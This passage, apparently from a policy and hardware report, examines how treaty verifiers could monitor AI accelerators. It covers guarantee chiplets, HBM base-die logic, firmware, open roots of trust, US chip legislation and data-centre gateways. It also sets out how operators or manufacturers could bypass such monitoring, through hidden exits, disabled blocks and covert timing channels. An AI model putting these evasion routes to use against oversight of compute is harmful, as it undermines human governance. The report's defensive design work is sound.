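The weakness of this design is that the I/O die controls what enters the buffer. If its designer made certain transfers skip the buffer, the guarantee chip would have no record of them. Petrie and Aarne mention comparing logs from different accelerators, which could expose a transfer that appears at only one end, but not one that two I/O dies of the same design both left out. The verifier therefore also has to audit at least part of the I/O die, which is larger than the guarantee chip and probably proprietary.

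A guarantee chip that only reads copies of traffic could still block the traffic if it controlled the encryption keys. The I/O die would encrypt the traffic but would need a session key from the guarantee chip, which could withhold it. Withholding the key would stop a whole connection rather than a single message.

UCIe 3.0 may offer another way. Das Sharma describes two wires that run to several chiplets in a package. Any chiplet that overheats can signal on one wire to make all of them slow down, or on the other to trigger an emergency shutdown. A guarantee chip attached to the same wires could slow or shut down the accelerator when it broke a rule. The consortium designed the wires to manage heat, and this use is only an inference from how they work. It would depend on the compute dies responding, and on the enclosure protecting the external power supply that receives the shutdown signal.

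### The base die of a memory stack

Each HBM stack sits on a base die that connects its memory dies to the rest of the package. In earlier generations, makers built this die with the same process as the memory, which suits storage but leaves little room for logic. Ahmad and colleagues report that this changed with HBM4. Samsung now uses its own 4 nm logic process for the base die, and SK Hynix uses a 12 nm TSMC process.

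Samsung has used the extra room for a programmable test engine to find faults. The engine can issue all the standard row and column commands at the memory's full speed, whereas the previous generation's engine could run only a few fixed patterns. So one HBM maker already puts programmable logic with full access to the memory on the base die, which is close to what a guarantee processor would need.

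Petrie and Aarne find this site promising because the logic would have direct access to the model's weights and other data, so it could take snapshots and recheck samples of the computation. They also note that HBM is hard to make and present in nearly every leading accelerator, and that one design might serve several of them. Samsung's 36 GB stack can transfer 3.3 TB/s, so reading all of it for a snapshot would take about 11 milliseconds. The accelerator would have to pause its writes during the read, or the snapshot would mix old and new data.

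However, logic in the base die could not monitor communication directly. Data from another accelerator would arrive as an ordinary write from the compute die, with nothing to show which machine sent it. Some data might never reach the memory, because the MI455X also has 192 MB of cache on each fabric die. An accelerator also normally spreads its data over all its memory stacks, so each base die would hold only fragments, and the stacks have no direct link for comparing them.

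A single memory stack can carry nearly as much data as the MI455X's entire scale-up traffic, and the MI455X has twelve stacks. Fully encrypting or inspecting memory traffic at the base die would therefore take far more processing than doing so on the I/O link. Sampling is more realistic, so the base die is better suited to supporting a guarantee chip on the link than to replacing it.

| | Pass-through chiplet | Chiplet reading a buffer | Logic in the HBM base die |
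|---|---|---|---|
| Data available | All traffic on the link | What the I/O die copies | Reads and writes in one stack |
| Power for added links | About 14 W | About 2 W per module | None |
| Link between accelerators | Can read and block it | Can read selected parts; blocks by withholding keys | Cannot identify the other accelerator |
| Other dies to trust | None for this link | The I/O die | The compute die, for the source of the data |
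| Companies that must agree | Package designer | Package and I/O die designers | HBM maker and accelerator designer |

The number of companies involved could change. In Design & Reuse's *2-16Gbps Die-to-Die (D2D) Multi-Protocol IO Supporting BOW, OHBI and UCIe*, a vendor promotes custom base dies that connect to the compute die over UCIe. An accelerator designer that ordered its own base die could add guarantee logic without waiting for a standard HBM product to include it.

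### Research on packages with untrusted chiplets

Hardware security researchers have studied the related problem of building a trustworthy system from chiplets that may contain malicious circuits. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) puts security checks in an active interposer, a silicon interposer that contains transistors as well as wires. The chiplets can communicate only through the interposer, so the chiplets' designers can't remove the checks.

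The design has 64 small Arm cores on four chiplets and another four chiplets for shared memory. A monitor in front of each memory compares every request with a list of allowed senders, addresses and types of access, and blocks anything the list does not cover. The interposer attaches each core's identity to its requests, which prevents one core from posing as another. In one test, core 2 tried to overwrite a result that core 1 had stored, and the monitor blocked the request and returned an error.

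Nabeel and colleagues laid out the chips with commercial design tools and simulated the attacks, but did not manufacture the system. The security features raised power by 13%, the longest signal delay by 1.1% and the area of the logic circuits by 9%. The extra logic fit without enlarging the dies. Each doubling of the number of rules roughly doubled most of these increases.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) reviews this group's later work, which adds checks for cache coherence, the process that keeps copies of the same data consistent between cores. A malicious chiplet could exploit that process to overwrite memory it has no permission to use. In simulations of a 64-core system, the checks slowed ordinary programs by about 4% on average. The review also reports that the secured design used 3.2% less power than an unsecured one, but that comparison doesn't isolate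 the effect of security on power use, because the researchers also moved the network and voltage regulators into the interposer.

These results support the idea of checking traffic between dies, but the overhead may be different on an AI accelerator. The longest delay in the 2020 design, 9.83 nanoseconds, limits it to about 100 MHz, while the logic behind a 64 Gb/s UCIe module runs at 2 GHz. The review doesn't cover dies stacked directly on top of each other, which is how AMD attaches its compute dies to the fabric dies, and it lists UCIe support as future work.

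The two settings also have different adversaries. Nabeel and colleagues assume that the system's owner is honest but the chiplets may be malicious. They trust the interposer's manufacturer and the assembly plant, and they exclude physical attacks by users. Under a treaty, the user may be a state that has a strong motive to attack the chip and may also control the assembly plant.

Williams and colleagues raise two objections to putting the security functions on a chiplet. If an untrusted company makes the chiplet, the chiplet itself may be compromised. The chiplet also receives only what the package's internal network sends it, so another chiplet may be able to bypass it. The first objection applies fully to a guarantee chip, while the second applies mainly to a chip at the side of the network, such as one that reads copies of traffic. A pass-through chip on the direct path to the I/O die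 receives everything that leaves through that die, but it can still miss data that leaves by other exits.

Nabeel and colleagues also warn that a security chiplet would become a bottleneck if all communication in the package had to pass through it. That matters less here, because scale-up traffic already converges on the I/O die.

An active interposer would avoid the extra chiplet, and mature processes such as 65 or 90 nm are good enough to make one. Williams and colleagues think a trusted domestic factory could realistically do so. Accelerators may move partway in this direction, as Ahmad and colleagues expect AI chips to adopt TSMC's active bridges, and the test package they describe appears to match the layout of AMD's current accelerators. The bridge's circuits only restore the shape of the signal and do not read the data. They would add about 2 W for the traffic in this example. A bridge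 with guarantee functions would need far more logic, and rival states might not all trust TSMC, which would make it.

### Who would make the chip

A government that distrusts the accelerator's maker may also distrust the factory that makes the guarantee chip. An older process would widen the choice of factories but make a fast link harder to build. Ahmad and colleagues report an encouraging result from Intel, which built a UCIe-S link in a 22 nm process that reaches 48 Gb/s per lane across 30 mm of ordinary package substrate. A link carrying 14.4 Tb/s each way would need 19 modules of 16 such lanes each. At the edge density that Rea and Choudhary give for this speed, each face of the chiplet would have to be about 13 mm long.

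Two rival blocs could each supply a chip, as Aarne and Petrie propose, with all traffic passing through both. Inside a package, this would require 16 modules, and the links would use about 29 W at 0.5 pJ per bit. The package designer would also have to include two chips from foreign suppliers in its most expensive product.

### Testing and the cost of failed packages

Makers test advanced packages in stages. TSMC, for example, tests its active bridge alone, then with the dies it connects, and finally in the complete package. A guarantee chiplet could go through the same stages, and its maker could replace any chip that failed the first test, before it is packaged. But if a good chip breaks during assembly, or one of its bonds fails, the GPU and memory in that package may be lost too.

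If an accelerator sells for $30,000, an extra 1% of failed packages would cost about $300 per accelerator sold. The supplier of a small chip might refuse to cover such losses, so the contract would have to assign them to the accelerator's maker, its customer or a government.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept a cost increase of 1–2%, rising to 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. A 1% yield loss would use up at least half of the increase they would normally accept, before counting the cost of the chip itself. Failures after delivery would add further costs, because a broken pass-through chip would cut the accelerator's scale-up link and nobody could replace the chip separately.

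### Confirming that the right chip is inside

Each guarantee chip would have its own private key, which it could use to sign a message from the verifier. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish a list of the public keys it observed, so that others could compare the lists. A valid signature would prove that a genuine chip had responded, but not that the chip sat between the compute die and the exit.

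Several research groups have worked on ways to confirm which chiplets are in a package. *Advancing Trustworthiness in System-in-Package* (Sami, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a dedicated security module. *Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation* describes a small module that checks that nobody has altered or replaced the chiplets, and protects updates to a hardware firewall's rules. This module is one of the closest designs to a guarantee chip, and it adds 0.49% to the area and 1.2% to the power of an ordinary chip.

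Other designs try to avoid a single security chip. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, 2025) checks chiplets' signatures using multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another. Its average area overhead is 3.05%. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads the check over several chiplets. These methods address counterfeit or substituted parts, but would be less useful against an accelerator maker that designed a genuine compute die with a secret second exit.

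*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) also looks for altered wiring. Its interposer sends signals along two routes of equal length and records which arrives first. It then shortens the slower route step by step until the order changes. The number of steps should be similar across the package, so a route with hidden circuits or a detour stands out. In simulations, the method added 0.23% to the interposer's area. It needs a reconfigurable interposer, which is still a research technology. It would probably miss a separate wire that left the tested routes untouched, and it does not cover chiplets that are malicious by design.

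Software reports have a similar limit. *Composite Enclaves* (Schneider, Dhar and colleagues, 2020) extends a protected program's signed report to cover the hardware attached to it. It assumes an attacker who controls all the software but has no physical access to the machine, whereas an accelerator's operator does have that access.

A verifier would therefore need to open some packages. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing scans of randomly chosen guarantee chips with the published design, and an inspector could examine the surrounding wiring at the same time. If a fraction *f* of packages contain a bypass, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. If 1% of packages contain a bypass, inspecting 300 gives a 95% chance of detection. At $30,000 per package, that costs $9 million if inspection destroys them. If only 0.1% contain a bypass, the same chance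 of detection requires inspecting about 3,000 packages, at a cost of about $90 million.

The inspector would have to choose the samples after assembly, without warning the manufacturer. Encryption would add some protection, because a package with a fake guarantee chip would have no valid key and could not join a cluster of genuine packages. But a manufacturer could still build an entire secret cluster from packages with fake chips. Finding such a cluster would depend on inspecting the factory and tracking its output.

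### Other ways out of the package

A guarantee chip on the scale-up side would miss all traffic through the MI455X's other I/O die, which serves the CPU and the network cards. That traffic includes the programs the accelerator runs. Covering it would require a second guarantee chip. The three network cards alone need 2.4 Tb/s each way, so the second chip would need at least one UCIe module on each face, and probably more to carry the CPU's traffic.

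Slow connections could also carry model weights out of the package. UCIe's management channel carries up to 800 million bits per second. If an equally fast bridge connected it to the outside, it could transfer a terabyte of weights in under three hours. The verifier would also have to check the test ports and any spare link circuits on the compute dies.

An inspector could test for a bypass by ordering the guarantee chips to block everything and then measuring whether anything still leaves the package. This would expose a bypass that is always active, but not one that a secret command activates. To rule out the second kind, the inspector would need the wiring plan of the interposer and substrate, and the position and purpose of every contact on the compute and I/O dies.

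Only the package designer has all of this information. The designer would also have to reserve space and cooling for the guarantee chip, move the neighbouring dies to within 2 mm of it, provide the internal protocol and repeat the package's reliability tests. Nvidia and AMD control both ends of the relevant links, so no other company could use a standard to force them to include the chip. Adding the chip would be easier in a custom accelerator that uses UCIe to connect to a purchased networking chiplet, but the accelerator's designer and the chiplet's supplier would still both have to agree.

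A designer willing to do all this could instead put the same functions on its own I/O die and avoid the extra hop, the eight modules and the risk of another failed bond. The separate chip is worth adding only if the other side would trust a small die from its own factory, or one it could fully inspect, much more than a block of circuitry on the accelerator maker's die.

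## Guarantee functions on the accelerator die

An accelerator designer can avoid the extra links and assembly risk of a separate guarantee chip by putting the guarantee functions on a die it already makes. It could write new firmware for the small management processors in current accelerators or add a dedicated block of circuitry to a future die. Neither option needs a connector or a gap between dies, so co-packaged optics and chiplets do not prevent them. But a verifier would have to trust the accelerator's designer, which the original flexHEG proposal tried to avoid.

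### Firmware on existing processors

AI chips often have small processors that handle general management, security and communication with the server's CPU. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 of them on each GPU, based on RISC-V, an instruction set that any company may use. The GPU System Processor uses some of these processors. It communicates with Nvidia's driver on the CPU and reportedly has full access to the GPU, including the memory controllers.

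Firmware with that access could monitor activity that never crosses a link. It could read the model's weights in HBM, examine a program before the GPU runs it, and read the performance counters that record how many operations the chip has done. It could also stop the GPU or block a program from starting. A device on a link can only hold back data, so the accelerator behind it can keep computing with whatever is already in its memory.

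Petrie and Aarne describe how an auditor could use memory snapshots, following a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. On-die firmware could carry it out like this:

1. At random moments, the firmware takes a snapshot of the accelerator's memory and stores a hash of it in protected hardware.
2. During an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and input data that the accelerator used between them.
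3. The auditor checks that the snapshots match the hashes and that the code and data lead from one snapshot to the next.

This exposes the model to the auditor. To keep the model private, the developer could declare the computation one operation at a time and let the firmware check each declaration. Alternatively, the GPU could accept work only through a software framework with a limited set of commands that are easy to check.

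The management cores are probably too slow to repeat much of the work themselves. Even at the H100's speed, keeping up with one of 192 multiprocessors, as Petrie and Aarne want, would take about 10 trillion operations a second. Forty cores that each performed four operations per cycle at 2 GHz would reach 0.32 trillion, or about 3% of the required rate. The firmware could use one of the GPU's own multiprocessors to repeat the work of another, but the verifier would then rely on the circuits it was meant to check.

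A verifier also has to know which firmware the chip is running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes two mechanisms that help. In secure boot, the manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and the chip checks the signature at start-up with a public key in its read-only memory. In remote attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign a report of what it is running. Secure boot needs no secrets on the chip, but remote attestation does, and anyone who extracts the attestation key can forge reports.

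An attacker with physical access can try to defeat secure boot by replacing the firmware and disturbing the supply voltage at the moment the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check may then pass by mistake. Designers can make this attack harder by repeating the check several times.

For a treaty, control of the signing key is a bigger problem. The manufacturer would have to approve the guarantee firmware and could later sign a version without the guarantees. An owner could also decline the update and keep running the old firmware. Some chips have rollback protection, meaning they refuse firmware below a stored version number, but this helps only after the owner has installed the new version once. Firmware on existing chips is therefore better suited to verification than to enforcement, because the verifier can at least notice when a chip sends no valid report.

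### A block designed into a future die

A dedicated guarantee block would have its own processor, memory and keys. The designer could connect it to the memory controllers and performance counters, and place it where data leave the die so that it worked as an interlock. The block's read-only memory could hold the public keys of several parties. This would prevent the manufacturer from replacing the block's firmware on its own, which it can do on today's chips.

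In a package with many dies, the designer also has to choose which die gets the block. On AMD's MI455X, covering every compute die would take eight copies of the block. The two fabric dies look like a better site because they hold the memory controllers. A block on an I/O die would be in the path of outgoing traffic but would lack direct access to memory.

The table compares the two on-die options with a device connected by a link, either outside the package or as a separate chip inside it.

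| | Device on a link | Firmware on existing cores | Dedicated block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between accelerators | Whatever crosses its link, if it has the keys | Only what the chip's circuits expose to the cores | All traffic through its die, if placed at the exit |
| Weights and other data in memory | Only if the accelerator allows outside reads | Yes | Yes, if connected to the memory controllers |
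| Programs | Those that cross its link, if readable | Yes | Yes |
| Operation counts | Has to estimate them or trust the accelerator | From performance counters | From performance counters or its own |
| What it can stop | Data on the link | Programs, or the whole chip | Programs, data or the whole chip |
| What the verifier must trust | The device and its enclosure | The chip, its firmware and the maker's signing key | The block and the maker's circuits around it |
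| Existing accelerators | Some external devices could fit | Yes, with the maker's help | No |

### Harder to remove but harder to inspect

Petrie and Aarne think a guarantee processor would be harder to tamper with on the main die than on a board. If the enclosure is chip-scale, an attacker would probably need advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale.

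The same masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) print the block and the rest of the die, so every die made from them contains the block. This also means that smugglers cannot divert accelerators that do not yet have it.

Putting guarantee functions on the accelerator die protects against smugglers better than against the manufacturer. Chip makers routinely switch off faulty parts of a die to sell the rest, and a manufacturer could disable a guarantee block in the same way. It could also pay for a second set of masks that omits the block. In a chiplet package, the protection covers only the die that contains the block, so a company that put the block on the I/O die could build other packages with an I/O die that lacks it.

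A block on the die also allows a stronger response to tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading thousands or millions of antifuses across the accelerator, which could not be done on a finished chip. An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently when it receives a high voltage. The chip would work only with the right pattern of open and closed antifuses, so a tamper sensor could disable it for good by closing many at once.

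The same integration makes the guarantee functions harder to audit. If the designer spread them throughout the accelerator, an attacker would struggle to disable them all, but an auditor would have to understand most of a proprietary chip. The functions would also be hard to move to another company's design. Petrie and Aarne compromise by keeping them in a dedicated block whose design the manufacturer can publish.

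How much the audit problem matters depends on who is checking whom. The US government could use an on-die block from Nvidia to check exported GPUs, because it has legal power over Nvidia and the operator abroad does not control the company. Under a treaty, though, China would have to trust Nvidia's block to report on American data centres, and the US would have to trust Huawei's to report on Chinese ones. In each case, the state under inspection could put pressure on the company that made the block. Passing the data through two chips from rival blocs, as Aarne and Petrie propose, would not help much if both chips relied on data from the accelerator's own circuits.

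### Nvidia's objection to built-in controls

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's opposition to built-in controls that could disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge and consent. He argued that such a control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit and users could not remove. He noted that Nvidia's GPUs also run medical scanners, air-traffic systems and cars, and warned that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology.

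Reber's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could obtain a copy of each chip's key and read the user's messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and users had less confidence in it because the government had access. Reber contrasted this with software for monitoring and diagnosis, which Nvidia supports as long as the customer knows about it and agrees.

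A guarantee processor used only for verification avoids most of this criticism, because the owner chooses whether to share the processor's signed statements. Its design would be public, so it would not be a secret backdoor. Ruiloba Portilla adds that advanced AI chips already have much of the hardware needed, and that using it need not compromise users' privacy or create a backdoor.

Petrie and colleagues also want the tamper response to be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. Changing the rules would require signatures from several parties, which removes the single key that made Clipper such an attractive target.

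Many chips already contain hidden processors with wide powers. Petrie and Aarne point to the Intel Management Engine, a closed processor inside many Intel CPUs that supports anti-theft features and the licensing of chip capabilities. Owners of Nvidia GPUs depend on management processors they cannot inspect and on Nvidia's control of the firmware. Someone who stole Nvidia's signing key could do a great deal of damage even if the chips had no guarantee functions.

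But the objection is much stronger against enforced rules. Outsiders could still stop the machine by withholding a licence or an update, even if the design were published. A bug in the update process could also stop many accelerators at once. Ruiloba Portilla lists misuse by an adversary and concentration of power among the concerns about chips that refuse forbidden work. Restricting the rules to large data-centre accelerators would spare most of the scanners and cars on Nvidia's list, but the data centres would still be at risk.

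Distrust of Nvidia's hardware is another reason for a more open design. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that Chinese officials alleged that Nvidia's chips already contained backdoors. Nvidia denies this, but a proprietary guarantee block would give those officials no way to check.

### Caliptra, OpenTitan and the limits of open blocks

Two open-source roots of trust show what a publishable security block might look like. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 as a block that designers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other large chips. It protects the chip's identity key, records a hash of the firmware at start-up and signs the result. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, is a more complete security processor with its own memory and cryptographic circuits.

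OpenTitan's first production version is a separate security chip made by Nuvoton and intended first for Google's Chromebooks, not part of an AI accelerator. Caliptra is closer to a guarantee function on the accelerator die. Nvidia and AMD support the project, but their support does not establish that any particular GPU contains Caliptra. A verifier would need the manufacturer to state which products contain it, which version they use, and what the manufacturer has connected to it.

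Both designs can help prove which firmware a chip started with, but neither is a guarantee processor, because they do not count operations or inspect the traffic between accelerators. A designer could build a guarantee block on either one by adding functions that monitor workloads.

Research on secure accelerators suggests that such a block would need extensive adaptation for each product. *SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reviews 51 designs for trusted execution environments, which protect a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Only 12 of the designs have public source code, and 43 support just one type of accelerator. Many do not encrypt the accelerator's memory and so cannot resist physical attacks. Most also lack features needed to make attestation reliable. The designs mostly protect a customer from other software on the machine, but a block used to enforce a treaty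 would have to resist the machine's owner, which is harder.

Even with an open block, outsiders can confirm only some things about a finished chip:

- **The published design.** Anyone can test the source code or prove properties of it. But the manufacturer turns that code into a physical layout with its own tools and the factory's proprietary cells, so nobody can match a chip to the code with a simple hash.
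- **The firmware.** Attestation shows that the holder of a genuine key signed a certain report. If the manufacturer issues the certificate for that key, it could also certify a chip whose circuits differ from the published design.
- **The physical block.** An inspector can remove a chip's layers one by one, photograph them and compare them with the layout.
- **The block's connections.** An honest block can still receive false information. If the accelerator's counters leave out some operations, the block will sign the wrong total.

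A small block is much easier to inspect physically. Suppose a microscope records 10 million pixels a second, each 5 nanometres wide. One layer of a 1 mm² block has 40 billion pixels and takes a little over an hour to image. One layer of a whole 8 cm² die takes 37 days, and a modern chip has many layers. An inspector could examine the guarantee block on a sample of chips, but would find it much harder to rule out a hidden circuit elsewhere on the die that bypassed the block.

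Reprogrammable circuits could make it harder to plant such a flaw inside the block. Petrie and Aarne suggest loading an FPGA with one of several layouts that do the same job, so that a saboteur in the factory cannot know which circuits will matter. A designer could include a small reprogrammable area on the accelerator die for the same purpose. The area's connections to the rest of the chip would still be fixed and would need the closest inspection.

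Open blocks therefore solve much of the problem for a verifier who trusts the manufacturer but wants to find mistakes. A verifier who suspects the manufacturer of cheating also needs evidence from outside the chip, such as power measurements or link traffic, to compare with the block's reports.

### The timetable

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding guarantee hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. They then use an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an older generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. The two estimates add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years. This period starts only when the manufacturers begin work, so the dates below assume that they all start at the end of 2026.

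| Stage | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| All leading new designs include the hardware | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
| Older accelerators are no longer useful at the frontier | About September 2030 | About November 2034 |

The fast case looks optimistic. Nvidia does not publish its design schedule, but Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major changes take about three years from design to release. Work that began now would therefore reach customers at the end of 2029, after Feynman, due in 2028. A small block that reused existing circuits might take less time, though the companies would also have to agree on what it should do.

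The displacement estimate depends on rapid growth. New chips make older ones irrelevant partly because companies install them in such large numbers, so displacement would take longer if construction slowed. Owners could still use the older chips for smaller models, and a treaty that covered those models would need another way to monitor them.

Petrie and Aarne aimed to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. New on-die hardware would arrive too late for much of that construction. Firmware would be far quicker, and is the only on-die option for the next few years, because it needs no new silicon and could reach chips already in use.

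Optics inside accelerator packages will also take years to spread. Even if every leading maker introduced them at the end of 2028, which is earlier than Nvidia's plans suggest, older accelerators would leave the frontier between about September 2031 and November 2032, by the same displacement estimate. A fast on-die programme could finish a year before that period starts, and a slow one two years after it ends. If the on-die work began only at the end of 2028, once the optics had arrived, it would finish between September 2032 and November 2036.

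### What Congress is proposing

The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal for chip security, would require much less than a guarantee processor. It would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips had gone to a forbidden destination. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill and that Senator Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. As of 4 December, the Act was not yet law and the final text could still change.

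*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version accepts security mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical measures such as periodic inspections. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that were already feasible at enactment, so new on-die hardware would be unlikely to play a part in the first round. Inspections alone might satisfy the text, in which case the chips would need no new function.

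Accounts conflict on whether manufacturers can comply. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's technical staff had privately told him they could comply. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

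On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its own monitoring software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and uses cryptography to check their integrity. It estimates a server's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The research centre CSET estimates that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

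Reber's post had defended optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, but it is no longer optional for these companies. Nvidia has thus accepted compulsory location monitoring, but not a built-in way to disable chips.

Spending on location checks could help fund parts that a guarantee processor also needs, such as protected identity keys and signed reports. The checks do not show whether a GPU is training a model or how much computation the training has used. The committee's version of the act also covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would give China no information about accelerators in American data centres.

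## Moving the checks outward to switches, racks and the building

A verifier who cannot get a trusted chip into the package can leave the package closed and move the checks outward, to a scale-up switch, a rack, the network between racks, the storage system or the cables that leave the building. Links farther out are usually slower and easier to reach, but checking there leaves more of the work where the verifier cannot observe it.

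Three proposals from 2026 develop this approach, but they share an author, Cankaya, so they are not independent confirmation of one another. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the building's edge. Cankaya also estimated the cost of taps at each level, under the blog name nacicankaya, and combined these parts into a full system in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI.

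### What each boundary leaves visible

| Boundary | What a verifier can read, if it is unencrypted | What the verifier misses | nacicankaya's cost estimate, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up switch | Data that accelerators in one domain exchange | Programs from the CPU; work inside one accelerator | – |
| Tray or rack enclosure | Everything that enters or leaves | How the accelerators inside share the work | – |
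| Network between racks | Exchanges between groups of accelerators | Everything on copper inside a rack | 0.2–1.5% |
| Storage links | Datasets, model weights and saved progress | Extra use of a model already loaded | 0.3–0.75% |
| Building's external connections | Prompts, scripts and answers | All internal computation | Under 0.01% |

**Scale-up switches.** Modified NVLink switches could copy or block traffic for all 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, but only Nvidia could build them. They could record only a small sample of the traffic, because 108 TB enters the switches every second at full load. Most of it is arrays of intermediate numbers, which mean little without a record of the prompts and answers they belong to.

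**Racks.** If an enclosure surrounds the whole rack, the verifier has to monitor only about 15% as much bandwidth as it would on NVLink. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests combining a tamper-proof server enclosure with a lock that disables the server if its operator breaks the rules. The combination would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster from such servers.

A larger boundary is acceptable for inference (running a trained model). Cankaya suggests enclosing pods of a few hundred accelerators, so that the heaviest traffic stays inside and the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) cross the boundary. For training, the boundary may have to surround the entire cluster.

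In the network between racks, the most revealing data are gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model's weights. Groups of accelerators that train copies of a model on different data have to average their gradients regularly, and splitters on the fibres can capture a sample of them. The cost depends heavily on the transceivers. nacicankaya estimates that switching to types that allow passive taps costs about 1% of the price of the data centre in an existing facility, but 0.1% if the buyer orders them from the start.

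**Storage.** A tap could hash everything on the storage links, because they are idle most of the time. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports that traffic on its file system averages about 3 GB/s and peaks at about 40 GB/s. For a $12 million unit of 256 GPUs, nacicankaya puts the added cost at 0.3–0.5% in the main text and 0.6–0.75% in an appendix. The listed parts cost $35,000 to $60,000, which supports the lower range. Adding $40,000 for new transceivers roughly gives the higher one.

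**The building's edge.** A unit of 256 H100s generates about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, including formatting, that is 0.77 Gb/s, about a thousandth of what one ConnectX-9 card can carry. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 Gb/s. nacicankaya allows for 100 times as much and estimates that this would take only 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. Colossus 1, an xAI data centre of this size, cost about $9.3 billion.

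All these estimates cover only parts, not guards, cameras or inspections. nacicankaya also had no measurements of real traffic at the edge of an AI data centre. The note recommends starting with the edge, adding storage taps within about a year, and extending coverage to the links between accelerators over several years.

### The gateway at the building's edge

Cankaya and colleagues place their gateway just inside the point where the data centre removes internet encryption, so it normally receives readable traffic. It treats an outgoing answer as follows:

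1. A device called an active warden overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers. Some of these fields have to be unpredictable, so the prover and verifier generate random values together. Each commits to a number before learning the other's, and the warden uses a combination of the two.
2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
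3. A chip that the verifier trusts hashes the contents and sends out only the hash.
4. A device that the prover controls receives the hash and retransmits it on its own schedule, so the verifier's chip cannot leak secrets through timing either.

Splitters between these stages let the prover recompute every hash and let the verifier confirm that the prover's device forwarded it unchanged.

The hash commits the prover to a record, because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the model writes a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the prover submits both prompts and both answers to a secure cluster, which runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and compares their hash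 with the original.

Hashes of very short messages would not protect the prover's secrets. A model might have a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible one-token packet and find the one that matches. Hashing 100 packets together removes this risk.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs. That would take 45,000 hard drives and cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Nobody has yet built the gateway, but similar equipment is in commercial use. For example, Germany's stock exchange operator uses 60 FPGA-based devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its network.

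### Audits without a shared chip

MIRI's system extends this method to the audit itself. Cankaya doubts that rival states can make the jointly trusted processor that flexHEG needs. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics and, according to Cankaya, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In MIRI's system, both sides need to trust only simple physical parts, such as splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures.

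The audit takes place inside the prover's data centre, on three isolated computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. An audit works like this:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them in over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the matching data to all three computers.
3. Each computer checks the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether it broke a rule.
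4. If the three results agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides receive it. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Repeating the computation requires fast accelerators, which the verifier may not trust. A small, simple processor therefore gives these accelerators the inputs but withholds the result that the prover declared, so that they can't fake a match.

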